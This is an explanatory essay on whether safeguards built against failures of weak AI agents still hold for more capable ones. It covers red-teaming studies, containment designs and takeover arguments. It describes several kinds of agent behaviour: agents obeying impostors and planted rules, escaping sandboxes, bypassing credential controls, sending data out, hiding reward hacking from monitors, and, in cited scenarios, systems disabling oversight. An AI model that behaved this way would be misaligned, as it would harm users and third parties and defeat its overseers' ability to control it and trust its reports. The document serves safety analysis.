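# Whether fixes for weak-agent interaction failures carry over to more capable systems

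## Early failures between AI agents and the safeguards that answered them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and its tools let it run commands, edit files, send email or search the web. The model reasons about its task, calls a tool, reads the result, adds it to its notes and repeats this loop until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

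By early 2026, many people were running AI agents around the clock, and the agents had begun to interact with each other and with strangers. Many things went wrong, mostly in simple ways. Agents replied to each other in loops, took orders from impostors, filled up their owners' storage and passed on each other's mistakes. The usual safeguards are rate limits, kill switches, sandboxes, identity schemes and monitoring. People disagree about whether these safeguards carry over, meaning that they still prevent the same harm when agents are more capable.

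An interaction failure is a harm that arises from agents dealing with other agents, or with several people, rather than from one agent working alone. Two agents that reply to each other all night are an example, even if each reply is sensible, whereas an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file has failed by itself. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats such hazards as a separate class because some are absent when agents work individually. In a cascading failure, for instance, one agent's error passes through a string of connected agents and does more damage than any one of them could. Testing each agent alone will miss some of these failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August 2026 report by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, adds that the agents may be acting for different parties,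 which can leave no single owner in charge of the whole system.

### The "Agents of Chaos" study

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to use, test and try to break six agents for the study *Agents of Chaos*. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging channels, lasting memory, tools and a scheduler. They were split between two Discord chat servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, on one server, used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5; Doug and Mira, on the other, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email and an unrestricted command line, and could rewrite the files containing its operating instructions. Each also had an owner with administrative control, and everyone else counted as a non-owner.

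The study's report describes eleven case studies and five further attempts that the agents resisted. On the project's home page, Shapira (2026) counts the same sixteen cases as ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour, because one of the eleven showed useful cooperation. A single instance is enough to show that a failure is possible, but the method does not measure how often failures occur. The setup was also less restricted than OpenClaw's developers advise. They do not intend an agent to serve several users, and they recommend keeping untrusted people out of its chat channels. Some of the failures therefore occurred without a safeguard that already existed.

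The researchers began testing for endless loops after a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one of them, Flux, down. A person had in fact been keeping the exchange going by stepping in every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to produce a loop on purpose. In the first attempt, a non-owner asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The next request was designed never to end, since every check altered the file Ash had to watch. Instead of looping itself, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, announced that the setup was complete and left them running. When the non-owner asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources and processes that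 would be hard to kill later, but then offered to build a version that could handle more.

In the third attempt, Ash and Flux compared notes on their projects, and Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's, and sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Only the fourth attempt produced a sustained loop between the agents. A non-owner told Ash and Flux each to reply to the other's posts with its thoughts and another question. They did so for about an hour, designing a coordination protocol as they talked, and then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Early accounts gave the duration as nine days, which the authors have since corrected. The conversation was therefore a smaller problem than the background programs, which had no stopping condition.

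A non-owner convinced Ash that they were its owner by copying the owner's display name on Discord. Ash had already marked this person's requests for information as suspicious. When they first used the owner's name, in the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name and the tone of the messages as enough. On the impostor's orders, it wiped the files that held its memory, its tool settings and its records of the people it dealt with, and gave up administrative access. Several researchers had tried to pass as the owner and failed before one succeeded. After the two weeks were over, a researcher used the same method to have Ash email a false and defamatory emergency warning to its whole contact list, which had dozens of recipients. Ash also tried to post the warning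 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

In the third case, a researcher suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" together, a set of rules for running the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher then added clauses for "holidays", days on which agents had to behave in some special way. One of these, a security test day, required Ash to persuade other agents to shut down, and Ash sent Flux manipulative emails to try to do so. Ash also removed people from the server, including some of the researchers, because of a table of supposedly banned members. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the clauses after each refusal, sometimes using the refusal as a guide, and Ash eventually complied with all of them.

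Passing the constitution from one agent to another took no such effort. When other agents asked about it, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules without being told to. Jarvis received the link this way, so whoever edited the constitution could then reach a second agent.

### Weak agents

The common problem in these cases was confusion about who was speaking, who was in charge and when a job was over. People started most of the agents' actions and supplied most of the direction, and the agents did not pursue projects of their own. OpenClaw offers two ways for an agent to act unprompted, a check-in every thirty minutes and jobs that run at set times, but the agents rarely used either. They asked for detailed instructions instead, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. An instruction to check email and respond when appropriate needed several days of revision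 because it did not at first specify when to stop, and the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered.

A weak agent is one whose failures come mainly from confusion or incompetence. It can still do some things well. Ash, for example, turned down more than fourteen attempts to slip it hidden or disguised commands. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same odd request to both it and Mira, and warned Mira. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to. Shapira and colleagues expect better engineering to fix some of the failures but suspect that others are inherent in how language models work.

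### Five safeguards

Most of the remedies come from ordinary computer security and resemble what users recommend to each other. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) sorts 543 pieces of advice from Reddit comments on the security of OpenClaw into seven strategies: giving an agent the fewest permissions it can work with, isolation, monitoring, checking third-party components, managing passwords and keys, human approval, and restricting network access. Caps on activity and ways of halting an agent are not separate strategies, perhaps because the sample consisted of security complaints and a runaway loop looks more like a bug. Official advice is similar. In May, guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and international partners called for strict privilege controls, continuous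 monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight.

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent or account may take in a given time. Similar limits cap the total number of steps, the running time or the money spent. All of them guard against endless loops and drained resources, and they work by counting, without any understanding of what the agent is doing. *Tool-loop detection*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, describes a more selective version. It records the last thirty tool calls, warns when a call has repeated ten times, and blocks the pattern at twenty repeats if the results show no progress. Because it looks for identical or alternating calls, it would probably have missed the hour-long exchange between Ash and Flux, in which every message was new.

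A cap works only if it covers the path that repeats. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects. In one of them, the program calls the model again as long as the model's output includes a web search request, and each round adds to the message history that the next call must process. The code has a break command, but it ends only an inner loop, so the outer one keeps running. Many agent frameworks include a limit that would prevent this, but developers leave it out, set it wrongly or attach it to the wrong part of the program. The scan covers only loops visible in source code, so it would miss two agents exchanging messages to no purpose.

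A kill switch is any means of halting an agent or cutting its access from outside, for cases where the agent will not or cannot stop by itself. During one dispute, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied again whenever somebody new addressed it because it had no way to block messages. A kill switch also depends on the judgement of the person holding it. The owner who took Flux down had a working one and used it because of a misreading of events. The switch must also reach everything the agent has started. Ending Ash's chat session would not by itself have stopped the two background programs, but shutting down its virtual machine would have.

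A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. It limits the damage from destructive mistakes, because an agent inside one can delete only the files that are there. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues ran each agent on a rented virtual machine instead of the researchers' own computers, where a standard installation would have had access to every local file and password. But a useful agent needs some outside access. Ash sent its defamatory warning through the same email account that carried its owner's ordinary mail, so the virtual machine did not prevent it.

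An agent identity scheme shows which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions. It addresses both impersonation and the kind of confusion in which Flux took itself for two agents. Ash had a crude form of it in the permanent account ID, which revealed the false owner in one channel, but Ash failed to check it in the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest that writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions would partly address this failure on Discord, though it would not help on platforms without a stable ID. They see a lasting weakness in any agent that relies on presented identity without cryptographic or other independent proof.

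People or other models can monitor agents by watching their actions, messages or chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers) for signs of trouble. Monitoring is meant to catch failures that raise no alarm, such as a rule document that changes overnight or a memory file that keeps growing. In its guidance on agentic AI, the Australian Signals Directorate warns that unexpected behaviour in one component can spread to others, which is a reason to watch the links between agents as well as each agent. Monitors also need evidence beyond an agent's own account, because agents in the February study reported tasks as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. A second agent may not be an independent check. When a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both rightly rejected the claim.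 But both checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over, and each took the other's agreement as support.

### Three meanings of "carry over"

Asking whether a safeguard carries over to more capable agents can mean asking whether it still binds them, whether it is still needed, or whether it is still enough. Two people can agree on all the facts about a rate limit and still disagree on whether it carries over, because one is asking whether agents still stay under it and the other is asking whether staying under it still prevents the harm.

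A safeguard binds an agent if the agent's actions stay within it. The misplaced limits that Hou and colleagues found did not bind even simple agents, so a safeguard can fail to bind for reasons unrelated to the agent's intelligence. A limit in the right place, enforced by software that the agent cannot alter, may still bind a much more capable agent.

Whether a safeguard is still needed is a separate question, because better models may stop making the mistake it addresses. OpenClaw's developers recommend their loop detector for smaller models, say that flagship models "rarely need" it, and leave it off by default, though they offer no measurements to support this judgement. They keep a second guard on by default for everyone, and users must expressly disable it to turn it off. After a conversation has outgrown the model's memory and the framework has condensed it, this guard aborts the run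 if the same call with the same result then recurs three times.

A safeguard can bind an agent and still have a purpose, yet not be enough, because harm can come by a route it doesn't cover. Ash's virtual machine, for example, protected the researchers' computers but not the people on the mailing list. More capable agents tend to get more tools, wider permissions and longer tasks, each of which adds routes for harm. Knowing the answer to one of the three questions therefore helps little in answering the other two. The loop detector may work perfectly and have little simple repetition left to catch, yet fail to stop two agents that keep each other busy with new, fluent messages.

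### Capability and strategy

"More capable" also combines two separate properties, capability and strategy. Capability is what an agent can do, including how long a task it can finish, how well it writes code, and how rarely it loses track of what it is doing. Strategy is whether it takes a safeguard into account when choosing its actions. A highly capable agent may not be strategic at all, and could write excellent software but simply stop when it reaches a limit. Strategy doesn't require hostile aims either, since an agent could plan around a safeguard only because it blocks the task its owner set.

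*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal, from conflict, where their goals differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a similar division. The distinction affects which remedies can work. Miscoordination keeps agents from achieving their goals, and common standards and better error handling can reduce it. Conflict and collusion, on this argument, occur because they benefit the agents that engage in them, and a clearer protocol does not remove that incentive. *Institutional AI* also argues that under certain conditions agents will inevitably move towards such conduct, whatever their safety training. That follows for agents that maximise a fixed measure of utility. How closely agents built on language models resemble them is an empirical question. The agents of February 2026 did not resemble them much,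 since they had to ask for instructions on answering email.

Some agent failures fall between confusion and strategy. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported on an agent that had removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user asked, and could not undo the removal. The agency classes this as specification gaming, which means meeting the literal objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. The agent was competent, and it harmed someone who had no part in the transaction. But it could have simply taken the shortest route to its goal, without considering any safeguard. It would have been acting strategically if, for instance, it had chosen that route because the other routes were subject to a check.

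A capable agent that doesn't act strategically will probably make fewer mistakes, so a safeguard may be needed less often, but the remaining mistakes can have wider effects, so the safeguard may not be enough. With a strategic agent, it is also uncertain whether the safeguard will constrain it, since the agent may look for cases the safeguard doesn't cover. The outcome alone often doesn't show which kind of agent was involved. Ash's two background programs would have kept running despite a cap on its chat messages, just as they would have if Ash had set them up to evade the cap. Ash openly described the trouble with the programs to the person who asked and offered to set up more, which suggests an accident.

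## The view that safeguards outside the agent keep working

Some engineers think it need not matter much whether an agent is confused or strategic, provided that the safeguard sits outside the agent, an approach usually called containment. A network rule that permits only three addresses blocks all others, whatever the program behind it is trying to do. The same is true of a separate machine for running the agent's code, or a password that expires after one use. These barriers do not depend on the agent being well-intentioned or confused, so they need not weaken as it becomes more capable.

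*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) illustrates the idea with refunds. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds, but software outside the agent blocks any refund larger than the purchase price and any second refund on the same order. The shop then knows it can lose at most the total value of its orders, without knowing anything about the model or the messages people send it. That limit can be high, since the agent might still refund every customer who asks, but a more capable agent cannot exceed it as long as the software applies the rules correctly.

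Brooker, who works on agents at Amazon Web Services, thinks careful prompting and training make agents more useful but cannot make them safe. People want agents because they find solutions nobody planned for, but that flexibility also makes it hard to guarantee their behaviour through prompting and training. In Brooker's design, the agent's code runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway. The gateway determines which tools the agent has and checks each call against a written policy. A fixed rule decides whether to allow the call, so nobody can get an exception through persuasion. The tools behind the gateway must also be free of unexpected side effects. Brooker believes most cloud services already meet this condition because their designers assumed some users would be hostile.

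Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, took the same position in an essay on 23 November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*, he argued that engineers should build systems that control outcomes whatever runs inside them, and keep the kill switch as a last resort, like a car's emergency brake. He also argued that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) quotes the essay's comparison of AI models to water, which gets into a basement through any crack in the foundation without intending to. This comparison gives sceptics considerable support, because if agents go through whatever gap they meet, a barrier with a gap will fail, and more capable agents will probably find smaller gaps.

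### Assuming that the agent will misbehave

Microsoft adopted this assumption after a year of running its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Four incidents changed the design, and none involved an attacker. In an early test, the agent's access token expired and it obtained a new one, bypassing the software that was supposed to issue it. Another time, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for doing so, so it sent the image to a free service on the public internet. It also found a customer's password during an investigation and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. In the fourth and most disruptive incident, the agent had instructions to make five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. A fault prevented it from finishing the checks, but it relied on its memory of a similar case and shut a machine down anyway.

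Microsoft traced the first two incidents to a design in which the controls on the agent were on the same computer as the code the agent wrote. The agent could read and interfere with those controls, and its code could use the computer's network connection. The company therefore moved the agent's code into a small, separate virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections unless a rule permits them. Programs in the virtual machine also now receive a placeholder instead of a real credential, and a proxy outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for the real credential only after checking the request. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination, so keeping a copy would not help the agent.

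The other two incidents are harder to prevent in this way. A password can appear as ordinary text in a file the agent is allowed to open, so Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets before they reach the model. The shutdown used a valid permission for the wrong action, and a network rule cannot distinguish a good shutdown from a bad one. For now, the agent may read freely, needs a person's approval for any change and cannot delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that will score each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. This guard would still be outside the agent, but it would have to assess risk, which is much less certain than checking an address. The argument for containment is therefore strongest where the safeguard limits what an agent can reach, and weaker where the agent's job requires the power to do harm.

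### Capping the damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage, which it calls the blast radius, grows with the agent's abilities and access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by damage, so if failures became ten times rarer but a hundred times more damaging, it would be ten times greater. Anthropic's remedy is to cap the damage, and it withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too large.

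The company's experience with other safeguards helps explain this preference. Its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each risky step, and they approved about 93% of the requests, paying less attention as the requests piled up. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Amazon has come to the same conclusion about human approval. Anthropic then added a sandbox that lets the agent work freely in one folder but denies it network access by default, which cut approval requests by 84%. It also built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code's actions, but the reviewer misses about 17% of the actions that overstep the agent's task.

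In a February 2026 test, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included collecting the employee's cloud credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences could not handle this case. The instructions came from the legitimate user, so there was nothing suspicious for a screening model to detect. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials where the agent could not read them would have stopped the theft without anyone having to recognise the trick.

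Anthropic matches the strength of the barrier to the people using the product. Programmers can usually judge a command before approving it, but many office workers cannot, so Claude Cowork, the company's product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with access to little beyond a folder the user has chosen. This isolation also kept companies' security software from inspecting activity inside the machine, and administrators now have to retrieve the logs afterwards. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and the product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, but the change shows that a company may loosen a barrier for convenience even when nobody has broken it.

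### The case from ordinary engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument well beyond software sandboxes. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep rising indefinitely and want to stop it from turning into dangerous power. They reject the alternative of letting systems become powerful and relying on alignment, which here means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend.

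Narayanan and Kapoor argue partly that a model often lacks the information it would need to behave safely. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is advertising a product or defrauding someone. A mail filter at the receiving end can still catch the fraud, and it works on messages from both people and machines. They think such downstream defences should be the main protection against both misuse of AI and AI systems that act contrary to their users' intentions.

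Many of the methods come from older fields. Least privilege, the rule of granting the fewest permissions possible, comes from computer security. Safety engineering provides fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and circuit breakers, which stop it when a measurement crosses a threshold. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is perhaps the most relevant to containment because it could rule out whole classes of mistakes in the barrier itself, though it would not help if the specification were wrong.

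The argument assumes that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, which is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to hold and consider control much more tractable if it does. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their view that control is enough without alignment. Much of the disagreement is about how much more capable an agent could become than its guards, and a well-designed gateway does not settle that question.

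### Learning by gradual deployment

Nobody can list every failure in advance, so the view also depends on discovering failures before they do much harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen through ordinary adoption, because a system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Anthropic reasons similarly about Mythos Preview, and expects wider release of models with comparable abilities to become appropriate as defenders strengthen critical systems.

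This argument is good for agents whose faults show up at low stakes, but weaker for an agent that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem for developers to work on before and during deployment, with AI helping to detect it. The argument also assumes that somebody notices the failures. Anthropic warns that after a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out, the log may show only a successful, authorised request, and an organisation reading that log would count the deployment as a success.

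Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is spreading into consequential work slowly enough to leave time to learn, yet within a year Anthropic went from refusing a level of access to granting it routinely. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that competition could push companies to deploy AI with too little oversight, but they think regulation of each industry can deal with this. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

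### Finding and closing the flaws

A flawless barrier would hold against any agent, but the barriers in use have had flaws, some in the software and others in the rules it enforces. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three ways a malicious project could run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed this software mistake by correcting the order of events. Another outside report concerned Cowork, which could contact only approved addresses, necessarily including Anthropic's own service. A planted instruction led the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. The sandbox had worked as designed, but Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a set of safe destinations, when it actually let the agent use everything available at each one.

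Microsoft has found similar gaps. An action its controls blocked through one tool was still possible through another, and an outside tool could start doing more after Microsoft had approved it. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) recounts how agents OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 hacked their way out of their controls.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its standard components, which security specialists have attacked and repaired for years, held up, while the parts it built itself failed. This supports using mature tools, but every deployment needs some new parts to connect them and new rules about what to allow. Anthropic also observes that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. A flaw that was harmless because no agent could find it may therefore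 become important with the next model, even if the barrier hasn't changed.

Whether containment carries over depends on whether defenders find and repair the flaws an agent could exploit before an agent exploits one. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft reports how long its flaws stayed open or how quickly it closed them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) offers limited evidence, reporting that the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The company had fixed some of them, but apparently not all.

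Imperfect barriers can still slow an attacker. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of attempts by the company's security testers to subvert various agents. Instructions to behave safely routinely failed, even with a second model as judge. Strict limits on outgoing connections made the attacks slower and less reliable, but the testers could often still get an agent to reveal passwords in the chat. The account includes no success rates, and the attackers were people manipulating an agent from outside, so it is only indirect evidence about an agent that tries to escape on its own.

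Most of these authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Brooker's examples of the box are AWS products, and Garman's essay appeared days before the annual AWS conference, where the company promoted new tools for controlling agents, according to TechRadar's *We're building the foundation for the agentic era* (2026). Microsoft sells both the agent and the sandboxes, Anthropic sells the products it describes, and NVIDIA includes its own sandbox among its recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor are academics who are not recommending a product of their own. The companies' admissions of failure are fairly credible because they had commercial reasons to keep quiet, but their assurances about which safeguards worked deserve more checking. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout advises customers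 to seek independent assurance when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agents and the controls. Anthropic has made independent checking easier in one case by publishing the code of Claude Code's sandbox.

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to favour defenders, who can examine their own systems thoroughly and fix them before an attack. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that automated tools have found software bugs on a superhuman scale for years. Attackers could download the same tools, but defenders had deeper access to the systems and eventually gained more from the tools. Newer models continue the trend. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Resilient Cyber's *Week of February 17, 2026*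 (2026). But someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and everyone who uses the software has to install it, while an agent may need only one flaw that is still open.

A company containing its own agent is well placed to win this race because it can inspect the whole barrier, test it with its best model and install a fix the same day. Organisations that an escaped or misused agent might reach often have none of these advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition will not be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They consider AI companies' current efforts to help defenders, including Anthropic's Project Glasswing, important but insufficient, and want public investment in defence for institutions that cannot provide it themselves.

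## The view that fixes tested on weak agents fail against strategic ones

Some people doubt that defenders can keep repairing flaws in time once agents start looking for them. Developers built most of today's safeguards after watching confused agents fail, so a good record mainly shows that the safeguards prevent failures caused by confusion. Sceptics have three reasons for thinking that this record won't extend to strategic agents. These concern the test conditions, what a repair leaves behind, and the pressure on people to carry on regardless. The reasons rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

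### A change of conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers can train and test AI only in conditions where they would survive a failure. The systems that worry him most will operate in conditions where a failure would be fatal. Safety therefore has to carry over from the first setting to the second, and he thinks the two differ drastically because a more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks. A problem may not appear in the weaker system, or a patch may suppress it there only for it to return in the stronger one.

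Yudkowsky's main example is a system that deceives its programmers by changing its outward behaviour to look better aligned. If we assume, for lack of other information, that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which such problems appear, about half of them would appear only after deception had begun, when developers could no longer take test results at face value. Some may appear even later, because an agent doesn't have to decide whether to overpower its operators until it has a chance of succeeding. Developers can simulate that choice and train against the bad answer, but he expects this to produce local patches that would break in a far more intelligent system.

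He also expects that a rapid gain in ability will break many safety assumptions at once, and compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but they later invented contraception, among many other things, in a burst of technological progress that was very fast by evolutionary standards. The comparison rests on a single case, and developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their results and correct their methods.

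Yudkowsky is writing about failures that kill everyone and so leave no second attempt. He thinks people could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited retries. His point about retries has little bearing on an ordinary rate limit, since most interaction failures allow them. A company whose agents waste a week's budget can change the limit and start again. His point about changed conditions still applies, because we learn little about agents that look for a way round a limit by testing it on agents that never did. He thinks containment works only on relatively weak systems, partly because the human operators can be manipulated. A persuasive agent might trick an employee, as Anthropic's researcher did in the credentials test.

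### What a patch leaves behind

The selection argument applies when an agent searches for ways to reach its goal and the fix covers only the failures somebody has noticed. It applies even if the agent is not superhuman and there has been no sudden leap in ability.

Suppose an agent can do harm by 100 equally likely routes, and developers have found and blocked 90 of them. This fix cuts harm by 90% for a weak agent that blunders into one of the 100 at random. A strategic agent that meets a block tries another route. If it chooses at random each time, it has a 10% chance of finding one of the ten open routes in one try, 65% in ten and 99.5% in fifty. If the developers then find and block nine of the ten, the agent needs a hundred tries on average instead of ten. That helps a great deal when each try is slow, expensive or conspicuous, but very little when the agent can make thousands of tries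 unobserved.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the search often succeeds close to the original failure. When a penalty rules out an agent's best option, the next best is often nearly the same option, changed just enough to escape the penalty. In its example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and the AI plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise that, and once the AI is a little smarter it plans to use cocaine. After further patches it considers inventing a drug the penalties don't cover, paying people to administer heroin, and running an advertising campaign for heroin. The AI behaves well after each patch until its abilities grow and new options appear. Eventually it becomes capable enough to prevent further edits.

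The argument applies only when the agent is searching for actions that lead to a goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list all the similar actions, and the programmers cannot specify exactly what they value. A ban on the centre square in noughts and crosses would hold, because somebody can check the other eight squares. For the same reason, a short list of permitted actions is safer than a long list of forbidden ones, and Arbital recommends using one. Containment often relies on a short list of what is permitted too, but a single entry can itself be complicated, as Cowork's approved address was.

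In a comment on the Arbital page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with much of this but doubts that sensible people would build an AI to maximise a fixed goal with a list of exceptions. The reply predicts that advanced agents will still search for the best option in some form. Agents built on language models have no such goal written into them, which supports Christiano's doubt. However, training is a search for whatever scores well, so it can select for failures that nobody catches, even if the model never plans to evade anything.

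Experiments on reward hacking, getting a good score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, show this happening. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the training method adds a penalty whenever it discovers a new bad habit. Some habits became much rarer once penalised. A habit kept growing, as it did in ordinary training, until a penalty explicitly covered it. Other habits persisted despite their penalties, so the list of penalties tended to get longer.

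A penalty can also change what a model reveals more than what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's analysis of a small training run in which the model's chain of thought affected its score. Talk of hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the chain of thought was hidden from the scoring process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

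Some models hide their cheating when prompts discourage it, but others admit to it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested such prompts on four fairly small models. The prompts delayed cheating and modestly reduced it. Two Qwen models hid or disguised nearly all the cheating that remained, whereas a Gemma model usually admitted to it.

### Competition and repairs that work for years

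In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano describes how a series of sensible repairs could still end in disaster. AI systems take over factories, shipping, construction, investment and weapons design. People understand what the systems are doing at first, but soon they can no longer judge a factory design or an investment argument. They judge by results instead, such as whether their savings grow or their cities survive in war games.

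In the early failures, a financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it say that all is well. These failures are easy to fix. Owners train their advisers with a heavy penalty for any fraud that comes to light later, use corrected audit figures, and check on the city by satellite. They also audit the auditors and add many more cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually discover and dislike, and for a long time this produces good results.

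The repairs are flawed because each one adds something people can measure and trains the systems to keep that measurement looking good. As long as people understand the world around them, the easiest way to avoid a bad report is usually to avoid the harm. But machines gradually come to build the factories, sensors and communications network, and to run the regulation. People can then no longer tell whether the world is safe or harm is going unreported. Asking another AI doesn't help, because it has also learned in training to prevent reports of trouble. In the end the systems disable sensors, replace their training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who would interfere. No smaller disaster gives warning beforehand, because the systems would have predicted and prevented any that people could see.

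The selection argument explains why the remaining failures escape the repairs. People suspect this but carry on because of competition. Many of them are frightened, and for some time they could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Meanwhile, the new economy is producing beautiful homes and useful products. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that people now have to understand a field fairly well to use AI in it, but that AI may take over the understanding too.

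The story shows how such a failure could happen, but not that it is likely. In it, alignment is somewhat harder and society more competent than Christiano expects, and he put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It centres on about three years of very rapid change. He thinks a much slower transition would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

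Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives competition a larger role. In his main story, companies adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, faster than banks and regulators can follow. They also supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

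Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up, and the ending is the same. The outcome depends little on who takes which step, so correcting one company or AI system may only let another take its place. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away.

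The two accounts suggest different remedies. Every system in Christiano's story is trying to make things look good, so systems that aimed for what their users actually want would prevent the ending. Critch considers changes to individual agents valuable but thinks reducing the competitive pressure is arguably also necessary. He gives no measure of how much pressure is tolerable and says this needs more work.

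### Gradual progress, traces and better behaviour

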